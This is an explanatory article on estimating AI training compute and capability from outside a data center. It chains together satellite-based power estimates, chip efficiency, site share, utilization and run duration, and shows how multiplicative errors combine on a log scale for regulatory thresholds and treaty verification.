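# How errors combine when AI compute and capability are estimated from outside a data center

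## What is being estimated, and through which steps?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers), while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Regulators care about training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but the best one now available before deployment.

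Two laws already use training compute as a threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its provider (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

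Under both laws it is the developer who does the sum. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers, lets them choose any method, so long as the result is in their own best judgement accurate to within 30%, and asks them to document their assumptions. One of the two methods it describes is a multiplication:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, H their theoretical peak speed, and U the fraction of that peak they achieved. In one example from the guidelines, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization, come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The company that ran the chips can calculate this from its own records. The other method calculates operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, but it is of little use to outsiders because developers of closed models often publish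 neither.

California's legislators seem to have recognized this weakness. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. One aim listed in AGORA's text is definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". This aim concerns future definitions and doesn't provide a way to check a developer's number today.

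Rival states can't rely on self-reporting. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state may refuse to limit its AI development if it can't trust the other side to do the same. They divide verification into two jobs: confirming that the declared computing was what the state claims, and confirming that there was no undeclared computing. The second job requires knowing the total, because declarations are weak evidence if the data center could have delivered ten times the compute they list. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate the total with instruments such as power meters inside the data center, with satellite images and public documents as supplements. An observer outside the data center has to rely mostly on those supplements.

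### The chain

Such an observer can still write down a multiplication, but has to start further back than the developer does:

**training compute = IT power × compute per watt × share of the site used × utilization × duration**

The first three terms replace the Commission's N and H, the number of chips and their peak speed, which the observer can't look up. Each term is a *link*, meaning one uncertain quantity in the chain of multiplications from observation to conclusion.

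**IT power** is the electrical power available to a site's computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Analysts estimate it first because a site's heat is hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI explains its method in *Methodology*, which documents a public database of large AI data centers. Its analysts count the cooling units in satellite images, estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans, multiply the count by the capacity, and divide by an allowance for heat from sources other than computers. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model gave 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. IT power is easy to confuse with the power of the whole facility, which is more likely to be the figure available from a substation or a press release. With Epoch AI's default ratios, 200 MW of IT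 power corresponds to 240 MW for the facility if one of the big cloud companies runs it, and 280 MW otherwise.

**Compute per watt** converts power into computing speed. It depends on which chips are in the building and how much additional power their servers and network draw. Because chips differ, the field uses a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI sets this at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. When the chips at a site are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying around the time the site opened.

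That figure for the H100 is its peak with 8-bit numbers. Its peak with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, is about half as high, which is why the Commission's example uses 989 trillion. The right figure depends on which format the developer used to train the model. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, but in 2025 Erben and colleagues called 16-bit the industry standard, "at least publicly". The utilization figure also has to be relative to the same peak, since 40% of the 16-bit peak is only 20% of the 8-bit peak.

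**The share of the site used** is the fraction of the site's computing capacity that went to the training run. The rest may serve customers, run experiments or belong to another tenant. Nothing visible on the roof shows how the capacity is divided. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building can leave it unclear who uses the site and how much of it they use, because the rental deals between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret.

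**Utilization** is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It can be low even when all the machines are on, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or over the network, or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish.

**Duration** is how long the run lasted, expressed in seconds in the formula. Erben and colleagues estimate that runs for state-of-the-art systems usually last two to four months. If the number of chips changes partway through, the European Commission has providers apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. An outside observer who notices the change can do the same.

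All this gives an amount of computation. If the question is how capable the resulting model is, the chain needs one more link:

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

*Algorithmic efficiency* is a factor for how much the developer's methods achieve with each operation, relative to a reference set of methods. With a factor of 2, the developer needs half as many operations as the reference methods for the same result. The estimate includes this factor because methods improve, so the same training compute produces a better model later than it did earlier. Erben and colleagues describe an improvement that the compute count barely reflects. Tülu 405B was made by further training an existing model. One late step, which tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the average evaluation score from 58.2 to 61.2. It took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five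 orders of magnitude less than the 4 × 10^25 used for the original model. Erben and colleagues call the gain marginal, but warn that steps that use so little compute can improve particular capabilities a good deal.

The observer then infers capability from effective compute, because the two generally rise together. This inference is less reliable than any earlier step. Some recent systems also give better answers when they compute for longer after being asked a question, and none of that computation happens during training.

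### The running example

The following site and its numbers are invented. The numbers stay fixed from here on so that the effect of each kind of error is easy to follow.

| Link | Central value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Compute per watt | 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW, at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s each | 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.96 × 10^20 FLOP/s at peak |
| Share of the site used | one half | 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s at peak |
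| Utilization | 39% | 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s achieved |
| Duration | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The figure of 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt is a round number for a site with chips somewhat more efficient than the H100. An H100 draws 700 W. Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server (a factor of 1.82) and for other computing equipment (1.14) raise that to about 1.45 kW, so a megawatt would support about 690 H100s.

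The 39% comes from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a separate database of AI models, which gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. The example takes the geometric mean of the two ends, the square root of 0.3 × 0.5, which is 38.7%. That is the value that lies the same *factor* away from both ends, and the table rounds it only for display. (With exactly 39% the product would be 6.67 × 10^26. The difference is far too small to matter here.)

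For scale, Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model that Tülu started from, on 16,384 H100s. The run in the example has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses about 16 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Its compute is 66 times the European threshold and 6.6 times the Californian one.

Those ratios compare slightly different things, though. The legal quantity depends on what the operations were for. The European Commission requires providers to count the computation that produced private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but lets them leave out model evaluations and failed experiments. An outside observer can't tell evaluation from training by the heat a building gives off. And if the developer generated its synthetic data at another site, that computation counts under the European rules but is missing from the chain of estimates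 for this site. In practice, most of this mismatch ends up in the estimated share of the site used, which is one reason to be suspicious of any confident value for that share.

### Why the errors are factors

None of the central values above is exactly right. We can most naturally express the possible error in each as a multiple, such as "within a factor of two", rather than as plus or minus a fixed amount.

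Errors are expressed as factors mainly because the links are multiplied together. When an observer gets one link wrong by some factor, the final answer is wrong by the same factor, whatever the other links are. If the site in the example has 100 MW of IT power rather than 200 MW, the training compute is half of what the observer thought. The same would hold for a 50-day run, or at 20% utilization. The effect of an absolute error depends on the other links. Overestimating power by 100 MW adds 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to the estimate for a 100-day run, but only half that for a 50-day run. Factors also have no units, so they can be combined across links, whereas an error in megawatts can't sensibly be added to an error in days.

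Plus-or-minus amounts also describe large uncertainties poorly. If an estimate of 100 could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true value lies between about 33 and 300, or from 67 below the estimate to 200 above it. No single amount describes both sides, and "100 plus or minus 200" would allow for a negative quantity of computing.

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so the European and Californian thresholds are one order of magnitude apart. A *90% interval* is a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate by the *spread factor*, k, gives the two ends of that interval. For example, an estimate of 100 with k = 3 has a 90% interval from 33 to 300. Epoch AI grades the entries in its model database as "Confident" (k =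 3), "Likely" (k = 10) or "Speculative" (k = 31), which correspond to about half, one, and one and a half orders of magnitude each way. Its figure for GPT-4 belongs among the speculative ones, because the training time and hardware behind it rest on secondhand reports.

Logarithms turn factors into ordinary distances. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the chain becomes an addition:

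ln(training compute) = ln(IT power) + ln(compute per watt) + ln(share) + ln(utilization) + ln(duration)

On this scale a factor of three upwards is exactly as far as a factor of three downwards, and the familiar statistics of sums applies. The usual assumption is that each link follows a *log-normal distribution*, which means that its logarithm follows the bell curve (the normal distribution). In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. So the *log standard deviation*, the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm, follows directly from the spread factor:

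log standard deviation = ln k / 1.645

For k = 3 this gives 0.67, and for k = 10 it gives 1.40.

For a log-normal quantity, "central estimate" here means the median, the value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The long upper tail makes the average higher than the median, by 25% when k = 3 and by a factor of about 2.7 when k = 10. Two observers with identical beliefs about a site could therefore publish quite different numbers if one reports the median and the other the average.

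The log-normal is also only an approximation for some of these links, because it has no upper limit, while a training run can't use more than the whole site or run faster than the chips' peak. If the central estimate is that a run uses half the site, the true share can be at most twice that.

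## How large is the error at each step?

Some links in the chain rest on tested methods and others on little more than judgement, but a spread factor looks equally exact either way, so the ranges below are labelled. *Measured* means someone took readings of the quantity itself. *Estimated* means someone inferred it from indirect evidence or comparable cases, with some indication of how far off the result may be. *Assumed* means the range is a judgement for the running example, which a reader with better information should replace. For an outside observer, none of the five links up to training compute is measured.

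### IT power

Epoch AI collected the published specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling units and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features visible in a satellite image, including its fans, its type and the floor space it takes up. Multiplying the predicted heat removal per unit by the number of units, then dividing by the allowance for other heat, mainly from power supplies and lighting, gives IT power.

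A cooling unit with given specifications removes more or less heat depending on its operating point (the conditions under which it runs), so its true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the prediction. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where its analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, the estimates were nearly perfect. For the Google building in Omaha, a permit gives a water flow that converts to about 212 MW of cooling, and the model's estimate was 210.5 MW. At other sites, the analysts could only compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that estimate.

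These results probably make the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, so the comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy at sites the analysts have never seen. A reference value that is itself an estimate can also be wrong in the same direction as the model. Epoch AI is more cautious about the model's general accuracy than its test results suggest, and expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the same figure as a warning to readers. This figure is the best available basis for the running example.

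It first needs converting, because the spread factor refers to a 90% interval. In a bell curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.282 standard deviations of the centre. If the errors are log-normal, then

log standard deviation = ln 1.4 / 1.282 = 0.262

k = e^(1.645 × 0.262) = 1.54

For the site in the example, 200 MW becomes a range of 130 to 308 MW. Under this curve, less than 1% of estimates would be off by more than a factor of two in either direction. That may be too optimistic, since the 80% figure doesn't measure how bad the worst fifth of the estimates are.

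Horinger, Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia, offers a rough check on the spread factor of 1.54. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of Epoch AI's work on the site, gives capacities of 286 MW for the cooling equipment, 304 MW for the electrical substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. These are somewhat different quantities, and an operator may not want enough generators to run everything. The largest is only 1.32 times the smallest, which is about what one would expect if the spread factor is roughly right.

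The factor of 1.54 applies only to sites without the following problems. A cooling estimate measures what a building can support, but the racks inside may be partly empty. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area. Without that report, an observer would have overestimated the site by about a third. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious external fans, though one such site can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. An analyst can also mistake one type of cooling equipment for another.

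### Compute per watt

The computing capacity a data center gets from each megawatt depends heavily on its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or 476 per megawatt. Epoch AI's newest figures for Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI company, SpaceXAI, are 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 1,246 MW, or 1,184 per megawatt. That is about 2.5 times Horinger's capacity per megawatt. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 2.6 times Horinger's capacity per megawatt.

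An observer who knew that a site had exactly 200 MW of IT power, but not whose chips were inside, still couldn't estimate its compute precisely. The site would have about 95,000 H100-equivalents if it resembled Horinger and about 237,000 if it resembled Colossus 2.

The ratio between the two sites' compute per watt mostly reflects their chips' specifications, plus allowances for the equipment around them, because neither site's figure was measured. Epoch AI believes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910C and 910B chips, and its *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Nvidia's B200 and B300 for the Memphis site. The research firm SemiAnalysis got a similar ratio by comparing complete systems from the two makers. Its *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 2.6 times the computing speed per watt of a Huawei system with 384 of the 910C chips. Tom's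 Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3 for the same pair, also citing SemiAnalysis. The exact ratio is uncertain but clearly well above two.

Knowing who owns a site doesn't always tell you which chips are in it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to its database, records a correction to another Huawei site, Wuhu, on November 6, 2026. The estimate of its computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the estimate of its power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. The earlier entry listed only Ascend 910C chips, 100,700 of them. The new one lists 22,800 of those, plus two other Huawei models and 83,600 Nvidia H20s. This change in the assumed mix cut the estimated compute per watt by a factor of 1.8.

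The running example takes an easier case, in which the observer knows who made the chips but not which generation they are. It assumes a spread factor of 1.5, which gives a range of 667 to 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. One way to judge that factor is to compare it with the pace of improvement. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the compute per watt of leading systems rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to about 1.4 years of progress, so the range still holds if the observer misjudges the age of the chips by up to that much in either direction. For planned systems whose chips don't exist yet, Epoch AI assumes slower progress, a factor of 1.26 a year, which would raise the margin to about 1.75 years.

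The range also looks reasonable when compared with actual sites. An H100 site has about 690 H100-equivalents per megawatt, by the calculation in the previous section, which is near the bottom of the range. Colossus 2 and Abilene are in the upper half. Lake Mariner, a site for Anthropic with Google's TPU v7 chips, has about 1,400 by the figures in Epoch AI's log. Horinger at 476 and the corrected Wuhu at 269 are far below the range, so the factor of 1.5 is defensible only if the observer has identified the chips' maker correctly.

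When Epoch AI infers the chips from the owner's purchases, it assumes that they go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, for example, this assumption implies Nvidia's B200. A disclosure by the company is much better evidence. In its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, SpaceX reported that the first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean the power of the servers alone and adds an allowance for other computing equipment, which raises the total to 239 MW. If the phrase meant all IT power, compute per watt would be 14% higher, which is roughly the uncertainty that remains once the chip count is known.

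### Rated power and actual draw

Every power figure so far has been a capacity or a manufacturer's rating, but servers draw less than their ratings. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined readings from a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from a cloud provider's H100 servers. The manufacturer rates these servers at 10.2 kW. Even compute-intensive training workloads drew no more than about 7.8 kW on average, or 76% of the rating. Estimates based on the rating had average errors of 27% to 37%, compared with about 11% for a model that Newkirk and colleagues fitted to the number of operations each server performed.

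This causes an error in the chain when the observer combines a figure for actual consumption with a conversion based on capacity. A cooling estimate gives a capacity, so it is consistent with the server allowance of 1.82, which Epoch AI derives from the same 10.2 kW rating. But if the observer of the example site obtained its electricity consumption for a busy week, and its servers behaved like those H100 servers, the figure would be about 152 MW. Multiplying that by 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt would give 152,000, when the site has 200,000. Over longer periods the gap can be wider, because machines also stand idle or undergo maintenance. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of these data centers at 60% to 80% of capacity.

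An estimate from ratings can also be too low, because an operator who knows that servers stay well below their ratings could install up to about a third more of them behind the same cooling equipment. It is hard to tell from outside how many operators do this. The measurements also cover only H100 servers, and newer ones may behave differently. The assumed factor of 1.5 for compute per watt has to allow for these uncertainties as well as the uncertainty about the chip generation, which is a reason not to make it smaller.

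### Utilization

Utilization has the narrowest range of the five. Epoch AI's range of 30% to 50% for large training runs gives a spread factor of 1.29, the square root of 50/30. This is an estimated range, because some developers report their utilization and analysts can compare an unknown run with known ones from the same period.

Epoch AI calls the range typical but doesn't say what fraction of runs fall inside it. Treating it as a 90% interval is an assumption, though it makes little difference to the result. If the range covered only 80% of runs, the spread factor would be 1.39.

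A typical calculation relies on an assumed utilization. The developer of ImageGPT, a family of image models from 2020, reported that training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilization of 30%. This gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A utilization of 50% would give 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, and the developer's description is consistent with both figures.

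The assumption about number format deserves more attention than the one about utilization. The running example assumes 39% utilization of the H100's 8-bit peak. If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers and achieved 39% of that lower peak, the true compute is about half the central estimate. That error is well outside a factor of 1.29, so the range applies only if the observer has the number format right. A developer's technical report on an earlier model could help with both assumptions, since it might give the format and the utilization achieved on similar chips.

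### The share of the site used

There is no method to test for this link. The running example assumes that the run used between 25% and 100% of the site, with one half as the central value and a spread factor of 2.

Colossus 2 shows why the range has to be wide. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes programming software, all use the site. An observer who knew how the three companies divided it would still have to guess how much of its share each one used for a single training run rather than for experiments or serving customers.

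A similar problem arises in estimating China's national computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the workloads of Chinese AI companies and concludes that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then estimates the number of chips in the country by dividing by the share of the installed fleet that is working at any given moment. The central value of 20% gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the range of 10% to 30% gives 5.6 million to 1.9 million. The author based this range on conversations and commonly used figures, and called the choice of utilization figures "quite contested". A national fleet includes chips in transit and in reserve, so the percentages don't carry over to a single site. But the share in use has the same role in both calculations, and it is the input that outsiders can observe least.

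A log-normal curve with these values puts 5% of the probability on runs that use more than the whole site, which is impossible. It also fits badly at the lower end, because a run could easily use a tenth of a large site, but the curve gives this a very low probability.

Evidence about tenants could narrow the range. For example, Epoch AI lists an announcement that Anthropic would use Colossus 2 from June 2026. An observer can learn from such an announcement who is using the building and since when. To determine the share, the observer would also need to know how much capacity the contract covers and have some idea of what the tenant was doing with it.

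### Duration

The running example assumes a spread factor of 1.5 for duration, so 100 days becomes a range of 67 to 150 days. Erben and colleagues give a similar range of two to four months for state-of-the-art systems, though theirs is slightly narrower and centred on a somewhat shorter run.

Satellite images help mainly with the earliest possible start of training. At Horinger, Epoch AI's analysts look for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in an image. On March 5, 2026, they saw no vapour above one building and a crane still standing over it. By May 12 its fans were turning. The building therefore went into full operation sometime in those 68 days, which is a long time compared with a 100-day training run. Spinning fans also look the same whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. The model's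 release gives the latest possible date for the end of training, but developers may test a model for weeks or months before releasing it.

Sites that are still growing present a further difficulty. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger rose from 87 MW on May 12 to 170 MW on August 18, 98 days later. A developer who trained a model there over that period could have finished with about twice as many chips as at the start. The observer would need to know when the new chips joined the run as well as how long the run lasted. The example avoids this by assuming the site stays at 200 MW throughout.

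### The five ranges side by side

The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the spread factor. The bottom three rows are the grades from Epoch AI's model database, for comparison.

| Link or grade | Basis | 90% range in the example | Spread factor (k) | Orders of magnitude each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | estimated | 130 to 308 MW | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Compute per watt | assumed | 667 to 1,500 H100-equivalents per MW | 1.5 | 0.18 |
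| Share of the site used | assumed | 25% to 100% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Utilization | estimated | 30% to 50% | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| Duration | assumed | 67 to 150 days | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| "Confident" | grade for a whole estimate | – | 3 | 0.5 |
| "Likely" | grade for a whole estimate | – | 10 | 1.0 |
| "Speculative" | grade for a whole estimate | – | 31 | 1.5 |

The grades are coarse. Epoch AI gives "Confident" both to figures that a developer reported directly, which leave little room for error, and to calculations in which the analysts had to assume a utilization between 30% and 50%. Both get the same margin of error, a factor of 3. Missing details can lower an estimate to "Likely", as with MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI calculations, which could change the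 result by a factor of four. The grade also covers a model's size and the amount of its training data, and it follows the least certain of the recorded values, so a poor grade may reflect uncertainty about size or data rather than compute.

Estimates that depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported training time and hardware typically get the label "Speculative". The running example fits that description fairly well, since its observer knows neither the exact chips nor the length of the run. Yet the widest of its five links has a spread factor of only 2.

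## How do independent errors combine when quantities are multiplied?

The five links of the running example have spread factors between 1.29 and 2. If their errors are independent, the spread factor of the product is 2.8. The 90% interval for training compute then runs from about 2.4 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, around the central estimate of 6.6 × 10^26.

Errors are *independent* if knowing the error in one link would not help the observer predict the errors in the others. This is a strong assumption, and it fails when errors share a cause. But the independent case has a simple formula, and the more complicated cases build on it.

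### Deriving the rule

Take two links, and let a and b be their errors on the logarithmic scale (the logarithm of the true value minus the logarithm of the estimate). Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the error in the product is a + b. Its square is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The variance is the average of this square over all possible cases. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, a high value of a is as likely to come with a low b as with a high one, so the term 2ab averages to zero. That leaves the variance of the first link plus the variance of the second. The same argument works for any number of links.

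Each link's log standard deviation is ln k / 1.645, and its variance is the square of that. Every term in the sum, including the total, therefore contains the same factor of 1/1.645², which cancels. This leaves

**(ln k)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … + (ln k₅)²**

where k without a subscript belongs to the product. To get k itself, take the square root of the sum and then the exponential.

Two links with a spread factor of 2 each give a product with a spread factor of 2.67 rather than 4, because the two errors often partly cancel. More generally, n links with a spread factor of k each give a product with a spread factor of k to the power √n. The rule also covers division, because dividing by a quantity only changes the sign of its logarithm, and the sign disappears when the logarithmic errors are squared.

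### The running example

| Link | Spread factor (k) | ln k | (ln k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.54 | 0.432 | 0.186 |
| Compute per watt | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| Share of the site used | 2 | 0.693 | 0.480 |
| Utilization | 1.29 | 0.255 | 0.065 |
| Duration | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| **Training compute** | **2.8** | **1.03** | **1.06** |

The last column adds up to 1.06, whose square root is 1.03, and e^1.03 is 2.8. The log standard deviation of the product is 1.03 / 1.645 = 0.626.

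The example's combined factor of 2.8 is slightly smaller than the factor of 3 for Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. This is odd, because the example looks more like a "Speculative" estimate, and that grade has a factor of 31. Five equal, independent links would each need a spread factor of about 4.6 to produce 31. Either the "Speculative" grade is very cautious for a case like this one, the example's ranges are too narrow, or the errors aren't independent. We can't determine which from the arithmetic, so the 2.8 is only as reliable as the five ranges and the assumption of independence.

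### Multiplying the worst cases

A cautious observer might instead multiply the tops of all the ranges, which gives a factor of 1.54 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.29 × 1.5 = 8.9 and a combined range from 7.4 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP. The individual ranges are 90% intervals, but the combined range is far wider than a 90% interval.

To see how much wider, note that the logarithms of the five spread factors add up to 2.19, while one log standard deviation of the product is 0.626. The upper end is therefore 3.5 standard deviations above the centre. In a bell curve, independent errors would exceed it about once in 4,000 cases. (The exact figure deserves little trust, since nobody has tested whether the bell curve holds that far out.)

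*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect for risk estimates. When an analyst multiplies the upper percentiles of several independent inputs, the result falls at a higher percentile than any of the inputs, and the gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) notes that concern about this hidden conservatism was one reason researchers turned from single estimates to probability distributions. In the running example, the observer would reach the product's 95th percentile by setting every link at only its 78th percentile.

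Someone protecting the public from a chemical may not mind erring on the high side, but for an inspector, an interval that is too wide hides violations as well as preventing false accusations. In the example, the worst-case range extends below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while the range from the proper calculation lies entirely above it.

Multiplying the bounds gives the full range of possible values if the bounds are absolute limits. It also gives the right 90% interval in the extreme case where a single cause determines all the errors, so that they rise and fall together.

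### Adding percentage errors

Many people learn a different version of the rule, in which the errors are percentages:

total % = √(first %² + second %² + …)

Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainties*, recommend this rule for simple cases. Their chapter is part of the guidelines for estimating national greenhouse gas emissions published by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. Those estimates are also products of uncertain quantities. In an example about dairy cows, the number of animals is uncertain by 3%, the manure solids per tonne of animal by 20%, and the weight of a cow by 4%. The rule gives an uncertainty of 20.6% for the herd's manure solids. The logarithmic rule gives practically the same result, a factor of 1.21.

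The two agree because the natural logarithm of 1 + x is close to x when x is small. For an error of 10%, ln 1.1 is 0.095. But for an error of 100%, ln 2 is 0.69, and an error of -100% would make the quantity zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Paciornik and colleagues call the percentage rule reasonably accurate for uncertainties below about 30%. They add that it can still give informative results when its conditions aren't strictly met, but it doesn't apply to division.

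Four of the five links in the example have errors above 30%. Their upper ends are 54%, 50%, 100%, 29% and 50% above the central values, and the percentage rule combines these into 137%. Applying plus or minus 137% to 6.6 × 10^26 gives a range from −2.4 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A negative amount of computing is impossible, and the upper end is also too low, since the logarithmic rule puts it at 1.9 × 10^27. The observer could instead use the distances to the lower ends, which are 35%, 33%, 50%, 22% and 33%. These combine to 80% and put the lower end at 1.3 × 10^26, about half of what it should be.

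In an earlier edition of the same chapter, the IPCC (2006) shows how to correct a result like this by keeping the mean and standard deviation from the percentage rule but assuming a log-normal distribution instead of a normal one. An uncertainty of plus or minus 100% then becomes a range from 65% below the mean to 126% above it, and the quantity can no longer be negative, which had a probability of about 2% under the normal distribution. The percentage rule also underestimates the standard deviation when errors are large, so the IPCC supplies a correction factor that rises from 1.06 for an uncertainty of 100% to 1.69 for one of 230%. Working with logarithms from the start is simpler than making these corrections.

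### Mixing different intervals

The 1.645² in the derivation cancels only if every range is a 90% interval, and sources use different conventions. The IPCC's percentages refer to 95% intervals. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on estimates of the AI chip supply chain gives 90% intervals, but its accuracy figure for IT power, a factor of 1.4, referred to an 80% interval. An observer has to convert ranges from different sources to the same confidence level before combining them.

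For a log-normal quantity, the conversion is a power. If z is the number of standard deviations from the centre to either end of the interval, then

k for 90% = (k for the other interval)^(1.645 / z)

| Probability inside the interval | z | Power that converts k to 90% | Equivalent of k = 2.8 at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 2.44 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1.036 | 1.59 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.282 | 1.28 | 2.2 |
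| 90% | 1.645 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 0.84 | 3.4 |

Every entry in the last column describes the same uncertainty, so two reports on one site could give "a factor of 2.2" and "a factor of 3.4" without contradicting each other.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting when AI might become transformative, states the uncertainty in its inputs in two ways. One input has an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000, or a factor of 10.5 each way. Another has a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290, or a factor of about 5.4 each way over a 70% interval. As 90% intervals, the factors are 20.5 and 14.7, so the first is about 1.4 times the second, compared with almost twice before the conversion.

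The effect of a mix-up depends on the link. If the observer of the example site had used the factor of 1.4 for IT power without converting it, the total would have been 2.7 instead of 2.8, a harmless difference. If the factor of 2 for the share of the site used were really an 80% range, the total would be 3.2. If all five ranges were 80% ranges, it would be 3.75.

A more serious problem is a range that is too narrow for its stated confidence level. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper on estimating how often components fail, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring warn that experts tend to be overconfident. When an analyst asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles, experts are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, a range that contains the true value only half the time.

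The ranges for compute per watt and duration in the running example are judgements of this kind. If they were 50% intervals, each factor of 1.5 would become 2.7, and the total would rise from 2.8 to about 5. Under the IPCC's rule, an analyst should treat a range as a 95% interval if an expert gives only an upper and a lower value, which would instead make the factors smaller. Given what Britton and colleagues report, it seems safer not to shrink a range merely because it is unlabelled.

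### Mean or median?

The central estimate of 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP is a median. The mean is higher, because errors of the same factor have unequal effects in FLOP. If the truth is 2.8 times the estimate, the observer has missed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the truth is the estimate divided by 2.8, the observer has overcounted by only 4.3 × 10^26. For a log-normal quantity with log standard deviation σ,

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

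In the example, σ is 0.626, so the mean is 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.2 times the median. At a spread factor of 9.1, the mean is 2.5 times the median.

A report should state the median, label it as the median, and give the interval with it. The spread factor applies directly to the median, and the median doesn't change when the analyst revises the spread, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

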